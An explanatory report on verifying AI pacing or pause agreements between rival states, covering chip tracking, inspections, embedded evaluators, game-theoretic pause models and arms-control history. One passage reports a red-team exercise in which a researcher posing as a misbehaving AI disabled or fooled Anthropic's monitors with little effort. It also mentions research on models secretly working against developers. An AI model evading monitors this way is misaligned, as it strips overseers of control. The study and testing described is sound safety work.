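Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so the parties could start with a register of every chip and its owner. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips are where the owners say, either by visiting or by having a trusted server send each chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The timing check fails if the owner extracts the chip's secret key and replies from another machine. The register would also miss any chip that was never recorded, such as a smuggled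 one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the task of checking compliance into three parts: keeping registered chips inside the system, stopping anyone from acquiring chips outside it, and finding capacity that is already hidden. Current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they would find a single rack (one cabinet of chips).

Many advances in AI begin on an even smaller scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few kitchen ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

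But a secret project with so few chips would struggle to use its discoveries. Developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. To test its ideas properly and train a powerful model, the project would need a much bigger cluster, which is easier to find.

### Checking what the chips computed

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need a record of what those chips have done. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a full record of the training run, and they would rerun short parts of the run to check that the results match the fingerprints.

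Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1,000 of a developer's 10,000 chips. Each randomly chosen chip has a 90% chance of not being part of the run, so a sample of 29 has only about a 5% chance of missing it. But if those 1,000 chips are in an unregistered building, no sample will include them.

Inspectors could also look for less direct signs, such as a chip's power draw and memory use. Cloud companies already offer tools that use similar signs to detect secret cryptocurrency mining on their machines. But a determined developer could disguise its work, and inspectors could learn little from these tools about why it ran a particular job.

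None of these methods is ready for use between rivals. Scher lists checks on the use of chips among the methods that still need significant research and development. Methods for proving which data went into a model also need more work. Another idea is to make chips run only approved models, but similar locks on films and music have a poor record.

### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Compliance with a middle pace would be harder to check than a shutdown of every large AI cluster, because the clusters would still be running. In a shutdown, inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines were off. Even the halt that Scher studies would let companies keep serving existing models to customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Under a middle pace, they would also have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden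 training.

Work that a slowdown would restrict can look very similar to work it would allow. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so much of the computing goes to running the model, as it does when serving customers. Safety research and capability research also use the same chips and tools, and often the same experiments. The AI Futures Project proposes a 25% share for safety research and a 5% share for capability research. A developer that used a fifth of its safety share for capability research, and labelled it as safety work, would double its capability research.

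A halt would also make some evidence easier to interpret. If all capability research is illegal, a sudden improvement in a model or an unfamiliar training method is a reason to investigate. Under a middle pace, developers would be allowed to improve their models and invent new methods, so an inspector would have to judge whether they had done so too quickly.

A fixed limit on computing power avoids some of these judgments, but better algorithms gradually make it obsolete. If they halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, then after two years a cap of 10^26 operations would allow capabilities that originally required 8 × 10^26. To keep the same limit on capability, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10^25. Inspectors would then have to watch many more clusters, including some only an eighth as large as those they watched before.

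### Inspections, interviews and informants

Restricting algorithmic research would keep a cap useful for longer, but governments would then have to check the research too. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways to do this, without settling which research to forbid. Eight deal with secret projects, 12 with organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and five with the use of known chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

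Site inspections are the most familiar method. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state may not refuse. No member has yet used that right. Inspectors visiting an AI developer could find chips, experiment logs and notes, but they have to know where to look, and the developer can delete files much faster than a chemical manufacturer can move a factory.

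Whistleblowers can reveal sites that inspectors don't know about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who expose secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for them and their families. Interviews with researchers could also help, since only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could set up either method without new technology.

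Both methods depend on people who know about the forbidden work, and AI could reduce the number of people who do. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 2% chance per year of reporting it. With 100 members, there is an 87% chance that at least one will report it within a year. If AI systems take over most of the research and only 10 members remain, the chance falls to 18%.

Scher favours automated checks at declared organisations. One AI system could review research code and flag possible violations, and another could search models' activity for signs of forbidden research. Governments could also station auditors at a developer full-time, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

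Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem for all these methods, particularly if AI systems can do research without human experts. Scher guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut work on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The paper leaves open how easily countries could verify such a ban.

### Evaluators inside the companies

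Embedded evaluators avoid some of these difficulties because they can see a developer's work and ask its staff what the work is for. Amodei called embedding them the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. By early December 2026, Anthropic had given one team broad access and OpenAI had agreed to narrower pilots.

The independent evaluators at Anthropic come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Earlier in 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). On 15 October, Anthropic announced that the team had begun to receive employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six people got company computers, office space and internal tools. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged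 information and details of model architecture (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run and is expected to test its monitoring systems. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

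The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Contact with staff | Broad, with some subjects excluded | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions in fixed categories | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information | One report, with redactions and no results on unreleased models |

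Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access was not comparable to that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes its access as "scoped". Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This could make staff interviews much less useful for exposing a violation, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

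In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

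Time is another constraint. Three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face spent only six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this criticism of the agents came from the researchers themselves.

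Anthropic's arrangements also raise questions about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

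OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so they will not show whether the company is keeping to a particular pace. METR has tried to measure pace at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews. Its main estimate, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined measure of benchmark scores.

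Access to internal models mattered because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. But the estimate is too imprecise to enforce a tight limit. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. If an agreement had allowed Anthropic to advance at 1.5 times its earlier rate, this evidence could not have shown whether it was complying.

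### How much would inspection give away?

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers, but it was allowed to remove anything non-public, a broader right than it had announced for the embedded team three weeks earlier. METR could say that its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but readers had to take much of that evidence on trust.

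The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection has to be intrusive enough to show a rival that nobody is cheating, but that what the rival learns may also help it gain an advantage. If every adequate form of inspection exposes secrets worth more than the agreement, the two sides will not make a deal, even if both would like to limit their weapons. Gan finds a similar condition for a pause in AI development. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout must not harm either country more than cooperation benefits it.

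The trade-off is mildest for chips. A register would reveal how much computing power a country has and where an enemy might attack it, but not how to build a better model. Research is far more sensitive, because an important algorithmic secret may be small enough for an inspector to remember and repeat. Anthropic withheld such information from readers of a report by evaluators it had chosen. It would have much more reason to withhold it from inspectors working for China, and Chinese developers would have the same worry about American inspectors.

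Automated checks could help protect developers' secrets by giving inspectors only the information they need. In Scher's version, an AI system would read a developer's code and report any violation without revealing how the code works. The fingerprints in Shavit's scheme could show that a developer had not altered its records, without disclosing the model.

But both sides would have to trust the automated checker. A developer might trick it, bypass it or give it the wrong code, and a rival might suspect that its builder had left a way to steal secrets. METR tested a related kind of system when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors' success depended heavily on their access, since they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been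 able to read the researcher's notes.

Private checks should work best for precise rules, such as a maximum size for a training run. A judgment about a developer's overall pace is harder to reduce to a yes or no. METR's researchers changed their minds several times about what might be holding back Anthropic's progress as they received more detailed information, and much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A rival that received only their verdict could not tell whether it agreed with them.

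## How long could an agreement between rival states hold?

Detecting cheating helps only if the other state still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, Gan calculates how much time two rival states would have to respond during a pause, and how long both would want to keep to it. In the main example, both would want to keep to it for about 19 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each state more than the agreement is worth. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the figure is not a forecast.

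### Why a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leading developer to those behind it. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so it helps less and less as the follower catches up.

Suppose the leader is six units of capability ahead and both advance by one unit a month. The follower gets 0.8 of its unit from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion weakens. Once the gap is down to three units, diffusion adds only 0.4 a month, and the follower's speed has dropped to 0.6. Near the end, it has little more than its own 0.2. The number of months it needs to catch up is

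T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ,

where G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With G = 6, a = 0.2 and δ = 0.8/6, T is about 12 months. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would need only six.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. The AI Futures Project suggested it, along with a lead of four to eight months, and Gan calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In this simplified version, diffusion must supply between 58% and 94% of the follower's progress, depending on the lead. In Gan's full model, it supplies 81% at first. Nobody has measured the real share. If Chinese developers depend less on American methods than Gan calculated, the United States could not safely pause for as long.

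### Why the time to respond shrinks

If both states pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. After two years, each state would have 16 times as much computing power, and a secret project could do its own research four times as fast. Diffusion would be no faster, so the catch-up time would fall by only about half.

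A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader's response window, the time it has to answer a breakout before the breakout becomes decisive, is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. An inspection system that takes ten months to expose a cheat would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though neither side's models had improved.

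### Is the agreement worth its price?

Gan tests whether the states would keep to the pause by giving each outcome a payoff. Survival is worth 1 to a state, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. If neither state breaks out successfully, they share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if nobody races, 20% if one state does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

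| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The state breaks out and its rival doesn't respond | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The state waits while its rival breaks out | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, rival states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by racing than by pausing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or races (1.0 instead of 0.6).

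With monitoring, a state that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, and it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. The state that broke out then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of a timely discovery is q, breaking out is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This equals the value of complying, 2.5, when q is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

Gan assumes that inspectors discover breakouts at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of a discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors must take no more than 31 months on average to find a breakout. A shorter window requires a higher m.

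A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither would accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. Gan sets this loss at 27m, where m is the monitoring rate, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time reaches this length 18.9 months into the pause.

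| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each state would be left with 0.70, and a race would give it 1.0.

Even at its best, this provides little security. Monitoring just strong enough to deter a breakout would fail to detect 68% of attempts in time. A government might want no more than a 10% chance of missing one. At the start of the pause, monitoring that reliable would cost 5.2, more than three times what either state would pay.

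Nor does monitoring guarantee an agreement. It turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, in which mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
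| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |

Matched safety research helps because the follower in Gan's model otherwise builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. In a simulated 36-month pause, raising the follower's research to the leader's standard cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each state is then less tempted to break out and will accept a higher monitoring cost, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. The states gain overall as long as checking the safety research adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

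With cheaper monitoring, Gan's game stops applying at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, but cooperation does not break down then. The follower needs 4.2 months to catch up, which is all the time left, so a later breakout could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule.

Rivals that are more alike have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no help from diffusion would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two states would never sign at Gan's baseline cost, but they could at half that cost.

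Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a disaster for the leader. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader keeps its promise for the full 36 months, the follower overtakes. But once in front, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is much slower than the leader's. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its brief lead, perhaps to disable its rival's forces. If all that matters is who finishes first, this follower has little reason to cheat, and the 18.9-month limit is much less relevant.

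### Slowing down while a rival races

In the simplified example, a leader that slowed to half speed without an agreement would never fall behind, but its lead would shrink from six units towards 2.25. Its rival's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about seven, leaving the leader much less time to stop if something went wrong.

Gan simulates several domestic rules for the leader while the follower keeps racing, and some of them make the world less safe. Two of the rules are versions of the AI Futures Project's ceiling on monthly risk and its rule that researchers may use only older models. They cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader's own programme from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country.

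| Leader's policy | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If both countries carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models only | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the older-model rule do badly because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to build models that are just as powerful but less safe. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly.

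The finding depends on Gan's assumption, used in the middle column, that the first country to finish can somehow make the other's programme harmless. If it can't, as in the last column, the ceiling doesn't change the total risk and the older-model rule reduces it slightly. The leader can reduce the risk further by cutting capability research to 0.85% of its computing power and using 25% for safety, but that still leaves a 67% risk and uses up its whole lead. A 24-month pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7% under Gan's assumption but leaves it at 79% without it, because both countries then finish their programmes. What happens after a pause may matter as much as whether either country cheats during it.

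### Could Plan A last until 2040?

Gan offers the model as a test of Plan A, the recommendation in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

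Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the deal, in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move almost all of them into data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of the chips. In the early 2030s, developers keep improving their models beneath a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those models to work on alignment. Plan A is a middle pace followed by a long pause. It would not feel slow, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe an economy that roughly doubles every year.

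The final pause is meant to last five years, about three times as long as the 18.9 months that the pause in Gan's main example could hold. But computing power would also grow more slowly than in that example, where it doubles every six months. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimates, which imply a doubling every one to three years from 2034. If the limit grew in proportion to the doubling time, the pause could hold for about 57 months with a doubling every 18 months, just short of the planned five years, but only 38 months with a doubling every year.

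This is a crude adjustment. Plan A pauses with much more capable AI than Gan's example does, and those models would speed up a secret project. The two countries would also be more alike because, as Forethought points out, Plan A makes all algorithms public and lets China nearly catch up in computing power. China may not consent without these terms, but in Gan's model they shorten the time to respond.

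The longer it lasted, the faster AI could improve itself if the agreement collapsed, because the stock of chips would keep growing. Forethought compares this stock to dry tinder. Computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. By this estimate, a process that would once have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 14 hours if it collapsed in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, a tenfold increase makes research only 3.2 times as fast. A cheat could also start using every published algorithm that the two governments had banned, an advantage that Gan's model leaves out.

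Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model this would stop the response window from shrinking, since it shrinks only because research capacity keeps growing. The approach has two drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and developers would have less of the computing power that lets them run large models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought's best argument is that governments can relax a limit on hardware later, but would have to destroy data centres to reverse a build-up.

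Prolonging an agreement carries its own risks. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, has lapsed, and that a nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat over a decade. Eventually, ordinary university computers could train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not monitor them all. Plan A therefore proposes moving as fast as safety allows.

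Gan does not model a moving ceiling, but the equations suggest that a leader that keeps advancing is harder to catch than one that has stopped. In the simplified example, a follower that broke out would need about 16 months to overtake a leader still advancing at a tenth of its old speed, and would never overtake one advancing at a fifth. But better AI also speeds up secret research. In Gan's full model, research becomes ten times as productive as AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts. A paced agreement could therefore start out more stable than a pause and become less stable as the ceiling rose.

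### Threats to resume, and to destroy

In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is that the other state starts racing again. That threat works only if the other state would rather race than wait. With Gan's payoffs, it prefers to race as long as a race between both states carries less than about a 53% chance of catastrophe. Above that, it does better to let the cheater race alone, so a rival that knows this has little fear of being punished.

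The AI Futures Project scenario, which supplies many of Gan's other figures, is much more dangerous than the game, with an 80% risk from a race. At first, no amount of monitoring could hold the agreement together, because the threat to restart a race would not be believable when racing is so dangerous. After 6.1 months, safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but the states have so little to gain from pausing that the agreement lasts only a few days. Both results use the same monitoring cost as the main example. Halving that cost extends the agreement in the 25% case to 5.3 months.

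Plan A adds a harsher punishment, which Forethought calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded permission from the other to keep running. A state that caught its rival cheating could withdraw its permission and destroy the rival's data centres.

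Forethought doubts that the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres would hold an agreement together. Suppose China catches the United States breaking the agreement to pull ahead. If China destroys the American data centres, it can expect to lose its own. Both countries would still have chips in storage, but the United States would have far more, so China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth of it. The United States might also have already copied its new model elsewhere. And because Plan A puts chip factories and most robots in similarly exposed zones, carrying out the threat would wreck much of both economies. Fear of retaliation, which deters attacks in a nuclear standoff, would here deter the victim from punishing the cheat.

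Forethought suggests, as one remedy, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat believable, but nobody could stop an attack triggered by a false alarm.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state tries to dominate others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first by quietly corrupting training runs or hacking the developer and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Each state holds back because it expects the others to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

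The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence cannot work in an AI race because every country shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Each country therefore ignores the risk and races. This is a good reason to doubt that fear of an AI catastrophe will restrain anyone, but it is a weaker objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which threatens to take away the prize.

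Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take MAIM more seriously but doubt it would last. Saboteurs can hit large data centres, but they can't stop chips and algorithms from improving elsewhere, so a developer might one day pass the old frontier without a large data centre. Better cyber defences, perhaps run by AI, could leave missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then bomb a site because it wrongly believed a forbidden model was inside. Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other will not tolerate. A government that does not believe superintelligence is near may carry on without realising that its rival is preparing to attack.

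Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that it is unclear whether MAIM would make war or loss of control more likely overall, since a race also risks both. The answer may depend largely on which state is doing the deterring. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it has no other way to compete. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove the threat of Russian sabotage.

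Sabotage might deter an obvious dash for superintelligence, but it would also be less useful for enforcing a middle pace, because no state is likely to risk a war over a rival spending 7% of its computing power on capability research when the limit is 5%. Plan A has a similar gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make all computing visible and covers mutual destruction in detail, but has no procedure for deciding which uses of computing power to allow. Governments sharing a capability ceiling would have to make such decisions constantly.

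### Giving each side a reason to stay

Monitoring can detect when a state breaks a rule, but it doesn't give the state a reason to keep accepting that rule as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. Friedman raises this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan addresses it partly by sharing the benefits. Every country could use the new models, and countries outside the original deal would get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth if they followed the rules. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would accept because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

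The parties would need to balance the benefits as well as share them. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold within ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

Gan's game gives some idea of how much sharing control could lengthen a pause. If the leader would win 55% of control in a race, and the agreement divides control in the same proportion, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.8, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to gamble. If the agreement instead gives each state half, with Gan's other figures unchanged, the critical window falls from 8.9 months to about 7.0, and the pause can hold for about 18 months. The leader would give up five percentage points of control and get a pause that could last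 about seven months longer.

A state would have to believe that the balance of power will stay where it is. Forethought worries that if Plan A collapsed without the promised destruction of data centres, China would enter the new race far stronger than it is today. An American government that shared this worry might refuse to sign, or leave early while it was still ahead.

### Rules for ending an agreement

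States may be more willing to join an agreement if they know how they can leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and NATO members that caps the computing power used to train a model. This is a form of pacing, because better algorithms and data would still bring progress and the parties would raise the cap in steps. The question is what should have to happen before each step.

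Finke looked at eight earlier international agreements, mostly on weapons and the environment, and found that none sets conditions for ending because it has done its job. They mainly say how a state may leave early. An AI agreement could use several tests, each with a weakness:

- A fixed date is easy to check, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can also spend the last months preparing to sprint.
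- A period without serious AI incidents is also easy to check. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a quiet period under the limits is poor evidence of what would happen without them.
- Progress in safety research and public preparedness comes closest to the real question. Experts would have to judge it, however, and a government might not accept their verdict.

Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out safety conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

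The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. Members should be free to respond before it finishes. Other agreements require between three months' notice (the Biological Weapons Convention) and two years' (the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922).

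A right to leave can be abused, since the departing state usually decides what counts as extraordinary. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty that limited missile defences, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But a state that cannot leave openly may cheat instead, which is worse for its rivals because they lose part of their response window before they discover the cheating, whereas an open departure gives them four months to prepare.

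Finke's five-year term is also hard to reconcile with Gan's result if computing power keeps growing quickly. Gan suggests either scheduling an earlier restart or making the detection standard stricter each year. Under the stricter standard, inspectors might have ten months to find a breakout in the first year but only five in the third, and the parties would have to agree at the outset to fund the faster detection.

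## What do arms limits between rival powers show?

Rival powers have limited weapons without abolishing them several times, and some of those limits lasted more than a decade. They lasted where each side could count the other's weapons from outside and would have had time to respond to cheating. Inspectors could probably count AI chips too, but AI changes much faster than warships or missiles, and the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work.

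### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, so the limits for the three largest navies were in a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, they also agreed not to start building any for ten years. The three largest navies later extended this "building holiday" to the end of 1936.

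The treaty provided for no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain that it didn't need any, because shipyards built these enormous vessels in the open and took years to finish them. Spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty admitted that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, but thought this unimportant because a large one would be obvious. Small excesses did occur. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, for example, exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons.

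The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained reserves, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Allied supervision of Germany after the war had shown that sufficiently intrusive inspectors could police such limits, but Britain refused to let inspectors into its own bases, where they would have discovered how low its stocks had fallen.

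Naval competition moved to ships that the tonnage caps did not cover. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built many cruisers of exactly the permitted size. A conference in Geneva failed to cap them in 1927. The London Naval Treaty capped them in 1930, though France and Italy stayed out of that part. The original treaty capped aircraft carrier tonnage separately, but it allowed the United States and Japan to turn unfinished capital ships into carriers. By the Second World War, carriers mattered more than the battleships the treaty was written to limit.

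Japan ended the arrangement. It had accepted a limit of 60% of American tonnage partly because the United States could have built a much larger lead in an open race, and partly because the Americans and British promised not to strengthen many of their Pacific bases. Many Japanese naval officers still saw the ratio as a humiliation, and their faction gained influence. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, almost 15 years after the powers signed it. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit.

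### SALT, START and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972 through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and New START later lowered the limits.

| Agreement | Main ceilings | Means of checking | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | About 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet missile launchers | Satellites | Five years; both sides then said they would keep to it |
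| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites | Never in force; both sides largely kept to it until 1986 |
| START (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | 1994 to 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | 2011 to 2026 |

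The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze similar to SALT I in 1964 but failed to agree. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success of SALT I to satellites. Because missile silos are large and do not move, satellites could by then photograph them well enough that neither side had to admit inspectors.

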